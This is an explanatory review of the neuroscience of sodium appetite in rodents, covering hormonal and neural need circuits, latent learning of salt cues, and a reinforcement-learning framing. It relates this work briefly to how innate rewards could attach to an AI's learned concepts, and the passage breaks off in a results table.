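# How innate reward circuits attach to learned concepts: evidence from sodium appetite and its meaning for AI goals

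## Salt, need and learning: what the question is

Sodium appetite is the drive to consume sodium that appears when an animal's body runs short of it. Physiologists have studied it in rats since the 1930s, at first as an example of how animals regulate their body chemistry. It later became a test of theories of motivation, because a laboratory rat that has never lacked sodium will, in its first deficit, act on what it happened to learn earlier about where salt comes from. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found this even with a lever that had only ever preceded a squirt of disgusting brine. Early experiments indicate that the rat's response to a lack of sodium is inborn, but the rat has to learn about the lever, since no gene can encode a particular lever or room. The question is how a hardwired circuit, as evidently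 happened here, can connect to the rat's learned concept of the lever and change the lever's value to the rat.

### Why land animals seek salt

Sodium is the main positively charged ion in the fluid outside the body's cells, and the volume of that fluid depends on it. It is nearly thirty times as concentrated there as inside the cells. Land animals constantly lose sodium, mostly in urine and sweat. The kidneys recover more than 99 per cent of the fluid they filter, and aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands, makes them retain more of the sodium in it. But Rowland (2023) explains in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* that they cannot cut the loss to zero, so the animal has to replace the lost sodium through food. Rain and river water contain almost no sodium, and most plants contain little, especially far inland or at high altitude. Meat is rich in sodium, so mainly plant-eaters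 run short. *Sex Differences in Salt Appetite* (2023) lists moose, caribou and sheep among the animals that visit salt sources when sodium is scarce, sometimes at considerable risk.

Rowland distinguishes sodium *appetite* from sodium *preference*, which is voluntary intake with no known deficit behind it. Many strains of rats and mice in good sodium balance prefer a weak saline to plain water if it is below about 0.15 moles per litre, roughly the saltiness of their body fluids. Well above that concentration, they prefer the water. In sodium appetite, a definite bodily state causes an animal to consume sodium it would normally leave alone. In an experiment by Bertino and Tordoff that Rowland describes, rats chose between a sodium-deficient food and the same food with salt added. Over the first two hours, sodium-depleted rats strongly preferred the salted food, even when it was 8 per cent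 salt. Rats with enough sodium avoided it, and avoided it more the saltier it was.

A sodium deficit can turn salt from something a rat avoids into something it seeks, whereas most needs, such as hunger, only change how much it wants something it already likes. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), rats with enough sodium licked less after tasting a salty solution, while depleted rats licked it vigorously. The paper describes salt as the only food known to switch between punisher and reward. Even if other foods do the same, this reversal makes salt unusually useful for experiments, because a stronger existing liking cannot explain why a rat approaches something it used to avoid.

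### An appetite the rat does not have to learn

The first strong evidence came from Curt Richter at Johns Hopkins University, who removed the adrenal glands of rats and reported in 1936 that the animals kept themselves alive by drinking concentrated salt solutions. Eliot Stellar explains in the lecture *Salt appetite* that a rat without these glands has no aldosterone, so its kidneys cannot reabsorb sodium and it dies unless it takes in a great deal of salt. When Richter replaced the hormone, both the sodium loss and the excessive drinking stopped. Stellar also retells a case that Wilkins and Richter published in 1940. A three-year-old boy licked the salt off crackers and bacon and, once he had discovered the salt shaker, ate salt by the teaspoonful. A hospital admitted him for observation and put him on a low-salt diet, and he died within a week. The autopsy found that tumours had destroyed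 his adrenal glands.

Richter measured drinking over whole days, so his rats could have learned to drink salt by sampling it, feeling better an hour or two later, and coming back for more. Alan Epstein and Stellar tested this in 1955. They let the deficiency build up in rats without adrenal glands and then offered them salt solutions for a single hour. The rats immediately drank to excess. They also drank more than usual at every concentration, from those rats ordinarily like to those they refuse.

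Even an hour might be long enough for a rat to notice some benefit from salt. In a later experiment, which Spector (2015) reviews in *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, Handal gave sodium-depleted rats a salt solution for the first time and recorded their licking. The rats licked hard within seconds of first sampling sodium chloride, whether weak or strong. They did the same with sodium bicarbonate but hardly licked potassium chloride or calcium chloride. No drink repairs a deficit that quickly, so the rats must have been responding to the taste of sodium itself. Spector notes that laboratory chow contains salt, so these rats had probably met the taste before, though surely never as a pure solution or as the remedy for a deficit. The main conclusion still holds that a rat needs no experience of being cured by salt in order to want it.

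Stellar and Epstein (1991), in *Neuroendocrine Factors in Salt Appetite*, concluded that sodium depletion triggers a "hard-wired, innate mechanism" in the brain. Here, a need circuit means a set of hardwired neurons that detect a bodily deficit and change how the animal responds to what would repair it. The evidence so far establishes a fixed link between a need and a *taste*. A genome can specify the taste, since the receptors for it grow in the same place in every rat.

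### How laboratories produce the deficit

Most researchers now use gentler methods than surgery to make rats want salt. The most natural is to feed the rats a sodium-deficient diet for about a week. The resulting appetite is small but enough to replace the lost sodium. According to Rowland, the method is laborious because rats can recover sodium from soiled bedding, so someone has to keep changing it.

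The standard quick way to make a rat need sodium is to inject furosemide, a diuretic that makes the kidneys shed salt and water. Stellar and Epstein describe two 5-milligram injections under the skin, followed by a low-salt diet, a cage cleaned of sodium, and as much water as the rat wants. The rat loses nearly all the sodium in the first hour or two, but its appetite for salt is still modest after three hours and takes about a day to mature. The rat also doesn't drink exactly as much sodium as it lost. In one study that Rowland reviews, rats kept for six days on a low-sodium diet lost 1.5 milliequivalents of sodium after furosemide (for sodium, a milliequivalent is a thousandth of a mole) and then drank 3.5. Rowland suspects that the strong salt solutions common in such tests encourage the excess, since rats that had to work for their salt took about half as much as rats that could drink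 freely.

A third method imitates the hormones. Richter had noticed that large doses of aldosterone make even normal rats drink salt. Aldosterone helps the body save sodium, so the brain may treat a high level of it as a sign of shortage. DOCA (deoxycorticosterone), a drug that mimics aldosterone, works the same way. Stellar measured how fast rats would run down a metre-long runway for a small taste of saline. Normal rats, even when mildly thirsty, ran more slowly the saltier the reward, while rats on DOCA ran fast for every concentration. Robinson and Berridge injected rats with DOCA and furosemide together in the evening, and the rats had a strong salt appetite the next day.

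All these methods are especially useful for studying learning because they can put an animal in a state it has never experienced. Rats raised on ordinary chow never run short of sodium, so an experimenter can train them while they have enough, induce their first deficit overnight, and know that their behavior the next morning doesn't come from previous experience of that state. This works only once per rat. Stellar reports that rats drink almost twice as much salt in a second depletion as in the first, even if they drank no salt solution the first time and made up the loss by eating normal food. The first deficit evidently changes the brain, regardless of what the rat learns from it.

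### What a rat can learn, and what a value is

Psychologists distinguish two ways an animal might learn about salt. In *Pavlovian* learning, one event predicts another regardless of what the animal does. For example, a lever slides out of the wall just before sugar solution flows into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The lever becomes a cue, a neutral thing that the animal has come to associate with a taste. The rat soon approaches the lever and nibbles it, although this brings no extra sugar. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, think the nibbling would probably persist even if it reduced the supply of sugar. In *instrumental* learning, the animal's own action produces the outcome. In another experiment from Spector's review, Quartermain, Miller and Wolf taught rats to press a bar for water, then depleted them of sodium and made the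 bar deliver weak saline. Within ten minutes the depleted rats were pressing far more than the controls, and the more depleted they were, the more they pressed.

The standard account of how a cue acquires its worth comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) defines its terms. *Reward*, written r, is a number for how good or bad the present moment is. It is positive for sugar and negative for brine. The *value* of a situation s, written V(s), is the total reward expected from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. It is the reward now, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

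A learner cannot observe that total in advance. *Temporal-difference learning* gets round the difficulty by letting the estimate for the next situation, s′, stand in for everything that lies beyond it. Each time the learner passes from s to s′, it moves V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The part in parentheses is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close at each step.

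Suppose a lever always precedes a squirt of brine worth −10, and nothing rewarding or aversive follows, so V(s′) is 0. If α is 0.2, the lever's value starts at 0, falls to −2 after the first pairing and −3.6 after the second, and is almost exactly −10 after fifty. The negative value also spreads to earlier states. If the lever appears in only one room and γ is 0.9, the room's value approaches 0.9 × (−10), or −9.

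Now the rat is depleted of sodium overnight and shown the lever again. It has had no new experience of lever and brine together, so V(lever) is still −10 and the rat should back away. If the lever keeps appearing without any brine, r is 0 and the value rises towards zero but never passes it. The value can turn positive only if the rat tastes the brine in its new state, where it might be worth +10. At this learning rate, that takes four tastings. Dayan and Berridge likewise conclude that in the real animals a stored value of this kind would have stayed negative in the new state.

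Treating "lever, seen while short of sodium" as a new situation with its own value does not solve the problem, because a rat in its first deficit has never been in that situation. Its estimate can only be its starting value or one carried over from similar situations, all of which were unpleasant. The problem is also not limited to salt. *Reward Bases* (2024) modelled rats that had eaten their fill of one of two rewards, and standard temporal-difference learning could not reproduce the immediate change in their behaviour and in the activity of their dopamine cells.

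### Concepts without labels

The formula leaves out *what* the lever predicts. The number −10 is the same whether it came from brine, an electric shock or a loud noise, so the stored number doesn't identify salt as its source. To behave sensibly in a new state of need, an animal must also remember what the lever predicts. This requires a *world model*, a learned internal representation that the animal uses to predict what will happen. Dayan and Berridge describe it as an internal map of events and stimuli. They call learners that use such a map model-based, and learners that store only values model-free.

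A world model explains part of the rat's behavior. It can store the fact that this lever comes before that taste, without storing whether the taste is good or bad. The rat must get that value from somewhere else, and all its memories of intense saltiness are unpleasant. The need circuit is the obvious source. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that a rule like "if short of salt, eating salt is good" has to be innate, since a salt deficiency can kill and trial and error is a poor way to find that out. He places the rat's rich and changing understanding of its surroundings outside the hardwired part of the brain that contains the rule.

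The need circuit is hard to connect to the world model because the world model's contents are learned and unlabelled. A newborn rat has no cells set aside for metal levers. Suppose, to simplify, that after training the sight of the lever excites cells 12, 340 and 871 in one rat and cells 55, 90 and 604 in its littermate. The genome was fixed before either rat saw anything, so it cannot contain the instruction "when 12, 340 and 871 are active, approach", and nothing about those three cells marks them as related to salt. The need circuit could rely on taste receptors if salt were on the tongue, but a depleted rat approaches the lever even when it is dry and there is no salt to taste.

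Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's ideas, makes the same point with a human example. Someone who blunders in front of an admired scientist feels shame. That feeling draws on inborn circuitry, but no inborn circuit contains the concept of a scientist or specifies which neurons will come to represent it.

Building an AI that learns its own world model raises the same problem as encoding innate rewards in a genome. The designer has to specify the reward before training, without knowing how the AI will represent the world or which part of that representation will correspond to what the reward is meant to target.

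## How the brain detects a lack of sodium and makes salt attractive

A genome can specify neurons that respond to particular hormones and tastes, and researchers have identified many of the neuron types behind sodium appetite. Most of the detail comes from mice, because genetic tools let researchers switch a single type of mouse neuron on or off. In *optogenetics*, they make the neurons sensitive to light and control them with light from an optical fibre. In *chemogenetics*, they give the neurons an artificial receptor that responds to an injected drug. To see which neurons sodium depletion activates, they often look for Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity.

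### Hormones that rise when sodium runs short

The kidneys release renin, an enzyme that starts the production of the hormone angiotensin II, when blood pressure falls or too little salt passes through them. According to *HSD2 neurons and the neural circuitry underlying sodium appetite* (Jarvie, 2018), angiotensin II narrows the blood vessels and makes the adrenal glands release aldosterone. Both hormones also act on the brain and can make an animal consume salt.

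Renin and aldosterone levels are a poor guide to how much salt water a sodium-deficient animal will drink. In an experiment by Rowland and Morian, renin activity in rats peaked three hours after furosemide and had fallen by more than two-thirds at 24 hours. Over the same period, the amount of strong saline that the rats drank in an hour rose from 4 millilitres to 10. Aldosterone rose about fivefold in the first twelve hours and then levelled off, while the appetite kept growing. This is probably partly because some of the neurons involved respond to aldosterone very slowly.

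### The neurons that respond to aldosterone

Most brain cells cannot detect aldosterone. Its receptor binds stress hormones such as cortisol at least as readily, and these circulate at 100 to 1,000 times the concentration of aldosterone, so they occupy nearly all the receptors. A cell can respond to aldosterone only if it has both the receptor and HSD2, an enzyme that inactivates the stress hormones and so leaves receptors free. In the mouse brain, the neurons with both lie in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the lower brainstem that receives signals from the tongue and internal organs. *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* (Gasparini, Peltekian et al., 2024) estimates that a mouse has about 240 of these HSD2 neurons. It also reports finding them in people, with an estimate of roughly 1,000 per brainstem based on only three brains.

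Geerling and colleagues found in *Aldosterone target neurons in the nucleus tractus solitarius drive sodium appetite* (2006) that HSD2 neurons become active whenever rats develop a sodium appetite, even if the rats have no aldosterone. Rowland reports that about 35 per cent of the cells contained Fos after six days on a sodium-deficient diet, and that this activity disappeared within two hours of the rats' getting saline to drink. Rats without adrenal glands showed at least as much activity after a single day on the diet, so something besides aldosterone must excite the cells.

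Angiotensin II is one such signal. Resch and colleagues (2017) recorded from HSD2 neurons in slices of mouse brain. Cells from normal mice fired less than 0.5 times a second, and cells from sodium-depleted mice fired about five times as fast. Adding angiotensin II to the fluid around a slice raised the firing rate, but adding aldosterone had no effect. Aldosterone raised the rate only when the researchers gave it to living mice for about ten days. Cells from those mice fired as fast as cells from mice on a sodium-deficient diet, and angiotensin II raised the rate further. Gasparini and colleagues suspect that aldosterone works by changing which genes the cells express, which would explain the delay.

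The evidence so far is correlational. Jarvie tested whether the cells cause salt drinking by activating them with chemogenetics in mice that had plenty of sodium. In four hours, these mice drank about 1.5 millilitres of 0.5 molar sodium chloride, a solution slightly less salty than seawater that mice normally avoid. Control mice drank about 0.2 millilitres. The treated mice drank no extra water, and their salt intake was back to normal the next night. However, inhibiting the same cells in sodium-depleted mice reduced salt drinking only slightly.

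Gasparini and colleagues got a more decisive result by studying aldosterone alone. When they infused it into the fluid-filled space beside the HSD2 neurons in mice eating ordinary chow, the mice began to drink 3 per cent saline. The most effective doses raised its concentration in the brain's fluid to about the level the researchers measured in mice after a week without dietary sodium. After they killed more than half of the HSD2 neurons, aldosterone caused almost no salt drinking. The two findings are compatible if aldosterone acts only through HSD2 neurons but angiotensin II can also act through a separate route, which would explain why a sodium-depleted mouse without working HSD2 neurons still wants salt.

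### Angiotensin II and the subfornical organ

That other route starts in the subfornical organ, a small structure in the lamina terminalis, the front wall of one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. The organ has no blood–brain barrier, so angiotensin II in the blood reaches its neurons directly. Matsuda and colleagues (2017) bred mice without the main angiotensin receptor and depleted them of sodium. Rowland reports that normal mice drank 0.9 millilitres of saline in two hours, while those without the receptor drank none. When the researchers removed the receptor from the subfornical organ alone, saline intake fell by about 75 per cent.

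Angiotensin II also causes thirst. Hiyama (2024), in *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure*, points out that the hormone rises by similar amounts in a mouse that lacks water and in one that lacks sodium, yet a mouse short of water should avoid salt. The subfornical organ contains separate neurons for thirst and salt appetite, and a further signal determines which set angiotensin II can excite. In a dehydrated mouse, the blood becomes saltier, which opens sodium channels in the glia, the supporting cells around the neurons. The glia then release lactate, which excites inhibitory neurons that suppress the salt neurons. In a mouse short of sodium, other cells release the messenger cholecystokinin, and the thirst neurons become less active instead.

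The salt neurons and HSD2 neurons both project to the same part of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a forebrain region closely tied to the amygdala. When Resch's team used light to stimulate the ends of HSD2 fibres there, mice licked for sodium, but stimulating the fibres that end in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay higher in the brainstem, had no such effect. The BNST is therefore a likely place for the two hormonal signals to combine. It is less clear whether HSD2 neurons need angiotensin II. Hiyama writes that they do not produce an appetite when activated alone, but Jarvie's mice drank salt without any added angiotensin. Angiotensin II may therefore strengthen or speed up the effect without being essential to it.

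The evidence about the subfornical organ is less consistent in rats, the animals used in most of the learning experiments. Rowland notes that destroying it reduces sodium appetite in some studies but not in others.

### Neurons that a mouse will work to switch off

HSD2 neurons also excite a group of cells in the pre-locus coeruleus, further up the brainstem. In *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite*, Lee, Augustine and colleagues (2019) identified these cells by prodynorphin, a molecule from which the cells make an opioid. Sodium depletion activated about 60 per cent of the excitatory neurons in the area, and more than 90 per cent of the activated neurons contained prodynorphin. Water deprivation did not activate the prodynorphin cells.

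When the researchers stimulated the prodynorphin neurons with light, mice with enough sodium drank 0.5 molar saline and licked a block of rock salt. They drank only during the stimulation. According to Rowland's summary, inhibiting the neurons in sodium-depleted mice cut salt intake by 75 per cent. Jarvie got a much smaller effect by inhibiting HSD2 neurons, which would be expected if the prodynorphin neurons also receive signals from elsewhere.

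Lee and colleagues found that mice dislike having the neurons that make them eagerly drink salt activated. They put mice in a box with two compartments and stimulated the neurons with light whenever a mouse entered the one it had preferred, and the mice began to spend less time there. In another test, the stimulation ran continuously and each press of a lever stopped it for 20 seconds. The mice pressed vigorously, which shows that they found the stimulation unpleasant enough to work to end it. They had already learned to press the lever to stop electric shocks, so they might not have discovered this solution unaided.

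Tasting sodium is the natural way to end the appetite for it. The researchers gave the prodynorphin neurons a protein that glows when a cell is active and watched them as sodium-depleted mice drank. The neurons' activity dropped almost as soon as the mice licked sodium chloride, and stayed low. Water, an empty spout and potassium chloride of the same concentration had no comparable effect. Sodium chloride mixed with amiloride, a drug that blocks the sodium channel in taste cells, had no comparable effect either. According to Rowland, one second of contact with salt quietened the neurons for several minutes.

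To separate the effect of tasting salt from that of replacing lost sodium, Lee and colleagues infused 0.5 molar saline directly into the stomachs of sodium-depleted mice for five minutes and offered them salt to drink ten minutes later. The mice drank as much as before. The infusion contained about 0.25 milliequivalents of sodium, slightly more than the 0.22 that Rowland and colleagues estimate a mouse loses after furosemide, so these mice had probably received all the sodium they lacked. Longer infusions did reduce the appetite, by 41 per cent after two hours. By contrast, water infused into the stomach soon reduced drinking in thirsty mice, and infused glucose soon reduced eating in hungry mice.

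In recordings from the same animals, drinking saline silenced the prodynorphin neurons, but infusing it into the stomach did not. At least part of the silencing signal comes from inhibitory neurons in the upper part of the BNST. These neurons become active when a depleted mouse drinks salt, respond much less if the salt contains amiloride, and connect directly to the prodynorphin neurons.

Other evidence in Jarvie's review suggests that salt attracts a depleted animal partly because it tastes better, as well as because it brings relief. Depleted rats respond to strong salt with more of the mouth movements they make to pleasant tastes. The taste of sodium also releases dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in motivation and reward, but only when they are short of sodium. Relief and a better taste could easily work together, and Lee's experiments do not show how much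 each contributes.

### Wanting salt and tolerating its taste

A sodium-depleted animal also has to overcome the bad taste of strong salt. Weak salt excites taste cells with the sodium channel that amiloride blocks. Above about 0.3 molar, salt also excites the cells that detect bitter and sour tastes. *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence*, a 2026 thesis by Yameng Zhang that includes experiments first published in 2023, examines whether one circuit both makes sodium attractive and suppresses the bad taste.

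Sodium-depleted mice drank weak saline even when it also contained potassium chloride, calcium chloride, magnesium chloride or bitter quinine, while thirsty mice refused all these mixtures. This tolerance is useful in the wild because natural salt deposits often contain the other minerals too. Zhang then stimulated the prodynorphin neurons in mice that had enough sodium. These mice drank both weak and strong saline but preferred the weak, and they rejected weak saline containing potassium chloride or quinine. The stimulation evidently made them want sodium without making them more tolerant of bad tastes.

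The tolerance comes from the subfornical organ. Zhang and colleagues measured gene activity in about 10,000 of its neurons and found that sodium depletion activated a single type, marked by the receptor Ptger3. Stimulating these neurons never made a mouse start to drink, but it made thirsty mice drink far more of the strong saline they would normally refuse. They also tolerated quinine and, to a lesser extent, citric acid. Stimulation did not make them tolerate capsaicin (the substance that makes chillies hot), a taste they had learned to avoid, or painful heat. When the researchers inhibited the Ptger3 neurons in sodium-depleted mice, the mice again refused weak saline containing quinine or potassium chloride.

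The two groups of neurons seem to work independently. Zhang found almost no fibres connecting them, and after the researchers killed either group, sodium depletion still activated the other. The changes also appear to take place in the brain and not on the tongue, since recordings from a taste nerve showed similar responses to salt in mice that were sodium-depleted, thirsty or neither.

These findings complicate the earlier work on the subfornical organ. When Matsuda's team stimulated the organ's salt neurons in thirsty mice, the mice drank more saline, but they would also have done so if the saline had merely tasted less bad. Inhibiting the neurons made sodium-depleted mice drink less, but the team's drinking tests used 0.3 molar saline, which is strong enough that mice need some tolerance to drink it. Some of the apparent appetite for sodium may therefore have been tolerance of strong salt.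 Giving the mice weak saline during the same stimulation would help to distinguish the two.

### How much of the brain the circuit takes in

Byrnes places innate rules like the one about salt mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The brainstem clearly plays a large part, since it contains the HSD2 neurons, the prodynorphin neurons and the first relays for taste. The hypothalamus also matters, because in studies that Jarvie reviews, damaging its lateral part or blocking dopamine receptors there with drugs greatly reduced salt intake.

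But the brainstem alone is not enough to produce sodium appetite. Rowland describes an experiment in which Grill, Schulkin and Flynn (1986) cut all connections between the brainstem and the forebrain in rats. Furosemide then no longer made the rats take in salt solution that flowed into their mouths, or respond to it with the usual mouth movements. The brainstem's sodium neurons lay below the cut, so they did not produce the appetite without the forebrain. Because the cut severed all of these connections, the experiment does not show which part of the forebrain is necessary.

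Studies of smaller injuries suggest that salt appetite depends partly on the extended amygdala, a group of forebrain regions that includes the central amygdala and the BNST. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, a review, reports that destroying either region in rats markedly reduced their intake of salt but not of water, food or weak sugar solution. *Could a ‘sodium switch’ in our brains help curb our high-salt diets?* (2026), an announcement from the Florey, an Australian research institute, reports a related finding in mice. BNST neurons that contain the opioid enkephalin influenced salt appetite when the body was short of sodium, but had no effect on salt preference when it was not. The announcement gives no effect sizes, but the result fits the idea that the BNST is involved in the appetite for salt when the body needs it, and not in everyday liking for salt.

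Byrnes's map is therefore too narrow for sodium appetite, which also depends on the lamina terminalis and the extended amygdala. His larger argument still holds, because a genome can specify neurons in the forebrain too. For example, the Ptger3 neurons are in the same place and have the same receptor in every mouse. But it becomes harder to tell the hardwired parts from the learned parts by their location, because the amygdala also stores what animals have learned.

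Beyond the BNST, the path to learned behaviour is only partly known. *Sodium Homeostasis, a Balance Necessary for Life* describes projections from the BNST to the ventral tegmental area, the main source of the brain's dopamine, but Jarvie notes that destroying this area does not reduce sodium appetite. Jarvie also cites an optogenetic experiment on the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Inhibiting the ventral pallidum stopped depleted rats from seeking salt in response to a familiar context, but they still consumed salt when it was available. This suggests that consuming salt and using a memory to find it depend on partly different neurons. Nearly all the circuit studies in this section measured drinking, while the activity that Robinson and Berridge recorded in response to a salt cue is part of the evidence on seeking.

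### Where the hardwired signals stop matching the need

As far as these experiments show, the innate parts of the system are a need signal, triggered by hormones, and a signal from the tongue that carries the taste of sodium. Both are proxies, detectable quantities that stand in for what matters to the animal, which is how much sodium its body contains. They work well in the wild because aldosterone rarely rises without a reason and things that taste of sodium nearly always contain it. An experimenter can make either proxy misleading, by raising aldosterone in an animal that has enough sodium or by offering it something that tastes of sodium but contains none.

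Aldosterone can make an animal seek salt even when it does not lack sodium. In a study that Rowland reviews, Formenti and colleagues infused the hormone into the hindbrain fluid of rats, which then drank an average of 130 millilitres of 0.3 molar saline in a day. That contains about 39 milliequivalents of sodium, roughly twenty times as much as an injection of furosemide removes. Gasparini and colleagues describe a milder effect in patients whose adrenal glands make too much aldosterone. Some of them report craving salt even though, unlike the boy whom Wilkins and Richter described, they already retain more sodium than they should.

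The taste signal can miss sodium that has reached the body, as it did when Lee's team used the stomach tube. Rowland describes a similar finding in rats by Wolf, Schulkin and Simson in 1984. They gave depleted rats 2.5 milliequivalents of sodium, at least as much as the rats had lost, and later offered them more. Rats that had received nothing drank 5 millilitres, while those that had swallowed the dose half an hour or sixteen hours earlier drank about 2. Rats given the dose directly into the stomach still drank about 3 millilitres up to four hours later, and the tube was about as effective as swallowing only after sixteen hours. Signals from the gut or the blood therefore also reduce drinking, but more slowly and weakly than taste. They probably help to end an ordinary bout of drinking too, since Jarvie reports that depleted rats drink more salt when it drains out through an opening in the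 stomach.

A more familiar failure is drinking more sodium than was lost. Rowland and his colleagues found that mice that had lost about 0.22 milliequivalents of sodium took in 0.33 milliequivalents when they drank 0.15 molar saline and 0.5 milliequivalents when they drank 0.5 molar saline. The stronger solution contained more than three times as much sodium per millilitre, but the mice only roughly halved the volume they drank. This may be because taste detects how salty each mouthful is but not how much sodium the animal has swallowed in total. Rats don't drink the excess when researchers make the saline mildly unpleasant, or when the rats' earlier food contained normal amounts of salt.

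Lee's findings make the excess drinking harder to explain. If a second of contact with salt silences the prodynorphin neurons for minutes, and those neurons must be active to drive drinking, a depleted mouse ought to stop after a few licks. Rowland points out that the proposed mechanism does not explain how much animals drink. Other parts of the circuit, perhaps those that make salt taste better, may keep the animal drinking after the unpleasant signal has stopped.

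An animal can also accept the wrong substance. Jarvie found that sodium-depleted mice and mice with artificially activated HSD2 neurons both drank more potassium chloride than usual, although it does nothing for a lack of sodium. Jarvie suggests that mice perceive it as a partial substitute. Greater tolerance of bad tastes explains the result less well, because the mice had plain water available throughout and the tolerance neurons do not by themselves make a mouse drink. However, mice with activated HSD2 neurons took sodium chloride when given a choice, and depleted rats do not make the mistake at all.

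Lithium resembles sodium more closely and is far more dangerous. Researchers inject lithium chloride to make rodents ill, as Zhang did in one of the comparison groups. Hiyama reviews cell experiments showing that the sodium channel in the glia of the subfornical organ lets lithium through about as easily as sodium. A detector that evolved to measure sodium can therefore respond almost identically to a poison. This channel monitors the blood and the brain's fluid, not the tongue, so the experiments do not establish that a sodium-depleted animal would drink lithium.

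## Rats remember where salt was before they ever needed it

The hormonal signals and the taste of sodium let a depleted animal recognise salt in its mouth, but they don't help it find any. An animal that remembered where it had tasted salt before it needed any could go straight back. From 1968 onwards, researchers tested whether rats do this. They usually let rats with plenty of sodium come across salt, then removed the salt and watched what the rats did during their first sodium deficit.

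Psychologists call this *latent learning*, which happens without reward and shows in behaviour only when a need makes it useful. Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, traces the idea to Hugh Blodgett, who in 1929 let hungry and thirsty rats explore a maze with no food in it. Once he put food in the goal box, they needed only one trial to do almost as well as rats that had found food there from the start. This was a problem for the behaviourists of the time, who thought that animals could not learn without reinforcement. Blodgett's rats had learned only the layout of the maze, whereas rats in the salt experiments encounter the salt itself when they don't need it.

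### A lever that once produced salt

E. E. Krieckhaus and George Wolf published the first of these experiments in 1968. As Spector describes it, they trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for something to drink. Three groups got solutions of different sodium salts, one got potassium chloride, one calcium chloride and one plain water. The researchers then depleted all six groups of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and gave them back the lever, which no longer produced anything. The rats that had worked for a sodium salt pressed two to three times as much as the others, regardless of which sodium salt it was.

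The design addresses several simpler explanations. There was no salt during the test, so the rats could not have been responding to its taste. Restlessness from a lack of sodium does not explain the pressing either, because the rats trained with water, potassium or calcium had the same deficit and pressed much less. Sodium might also have been a better reward than the other solutions and left a stronger habit. To check this, Krieckhaus and Wolf trained two more groups, one with sodium chloride and one with water, and tested them without depleting them of sodium. Neither group pressed more than the depleted rats that had never received sodium from the lever.

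Khavari and Eisman tested the habit explanation again in 1971 with sugar, which rats like much more than water. According to Stouffer, rats that were not deprived of anything did not keep pressing longer if they had earned sugar than if they had earned water or salt. Rats persisted only if they now lacked what pressing had earned them. Coldwell and Tordoff later got a similar result with calcium, so the ability is not unique to sodium.

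The rats must therefore have stored something about the taste of what they drank. A record of how rewarding each drink had been would not be enough, because a thirsty rat had much the same reason to value all six. Wolf concluded that depletion makes an animal search for salt, as well as making salt more rewarding when the animal gets it. The result does not show whether the rats connected the taste with pressing the lever or just with being in that box, a question Anthony Dickinson later re-examined.

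This learning was also rewarded in a sense, since the rats were thirsty and the solutions contained water. But the rats had no need for the sodium, which psychologists call an *irrelevant incentive*. Learning was also rewarded in this sense in many of the later experiments.

### Places and flavours

In 1970 Krieckhaus reported that sodium-depleted rats also return to a place where they had earlier found salt. So the memory can guide a rat towards a location as well as make it repeat an action such as pressing a lever.

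Damage to the part of the thalamus that relays taste normally prevents sodium-depleted rats from drinking extra salt. In a study that Stouffer reviews, Paulus and colleagues (1984) let rats drink a salt solution before damaging this area. When later depleted, these rats did drink more salt, but only if it was where they had found it before. If the researchers moved it, the rats drank no more than usual. Familiarity with salt alone cannot explain this, because the salt was just as familiar in its new position. The rats were apparently relying on their memory of the location to make up for a damaged sense of taste. Hartzell and colleagues found the following year that 30 seconds of drinking before the operation was enough.

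Fudim showed in 1978 that rats can link salt with a flavour, as they can with a lever or a place. Rats that had tasted salt with an almond or banana flavour preferred that flavour when Fudim later made them short of sodium. They had no action to repeat or location to return to, and needed only to have linked the two tastes.

Coldwell and Tordoff (1993) gave rats with enough sodium one flavour in salted food and another in unsalted food. The rats ate more of the unsalted food, so any liking they acquired should have favoured its flavour. But once they were depleted of sodium, they preferred the flavour of the salted food. This makes it unlikely that depletion merely brings out a liking formed during training, even though rats often like mild saltiness.

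Berridge and Schulkin (1989) paired salt with tastes that rats dislike, sour citric acid and bitter quinine. They measured the rats' facial reactions as well as how much they drank. Rats stick out their tongues at pleasant tastes and gape at unpleasant ones, even when the experimenter puts the fluid straight into their mouths. After sodium depletion, the rats reacted more favourably to a taste that had accompanied salt. Fudim's rats might have chosen almond only because it signalled that salt was near, without enjoying it any more than before. The facial reactions suggest that the taste itself had become more pleasant.

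Zhang found that sodium-depleted mice tolerate quinine, so depletion might have improved the rats' reaction to bitterness regardless of what they had learned. The important comparison is therefore between a taste that had come with salt and one that had not, since a general tolerance of bad tastes would affect both. Such tolerance also wouldn't explain Fudim's result, because almond and banana are not unpleasant.

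### Two rooms, one with salt

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005) describes a test that Eric Stouffer and Norman White developed at McGill University, in which the rat has nothing to press or taste. Stouffer's thesis describes a larger series of experiments with the same method. The experiments used two small compartments, one with striped walls and a wire-mesh floor and the other with black walls and wood chips. A thirsty rat spent half an hour in one compartment with a salt solution to drink, and half an hour in the other the next day with water. The compartment with the salt varied from rat to rat. After several pairs of days, Stouffer removed the bottles and let the rat move freely between the compartments for 20 minutes.

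The salt solution was about 0.21 molar, a little above the strength at which rats with enough sodium begin to prefer water. Stouffer chose it because thirsty rats given only one bottle drank about as much salt solution as tap water. The table combines four experiments. All the rats were thirsty during both training and the test.

| Drinks in the two compartments | Pairs of training days | Sodium-depleted in training? | Sodium-depleted at test? | Compartment preferred |
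|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt solution, water | 4 | No | Yes | Salt |
| Salt solution, water | 4 | No | No | Water |
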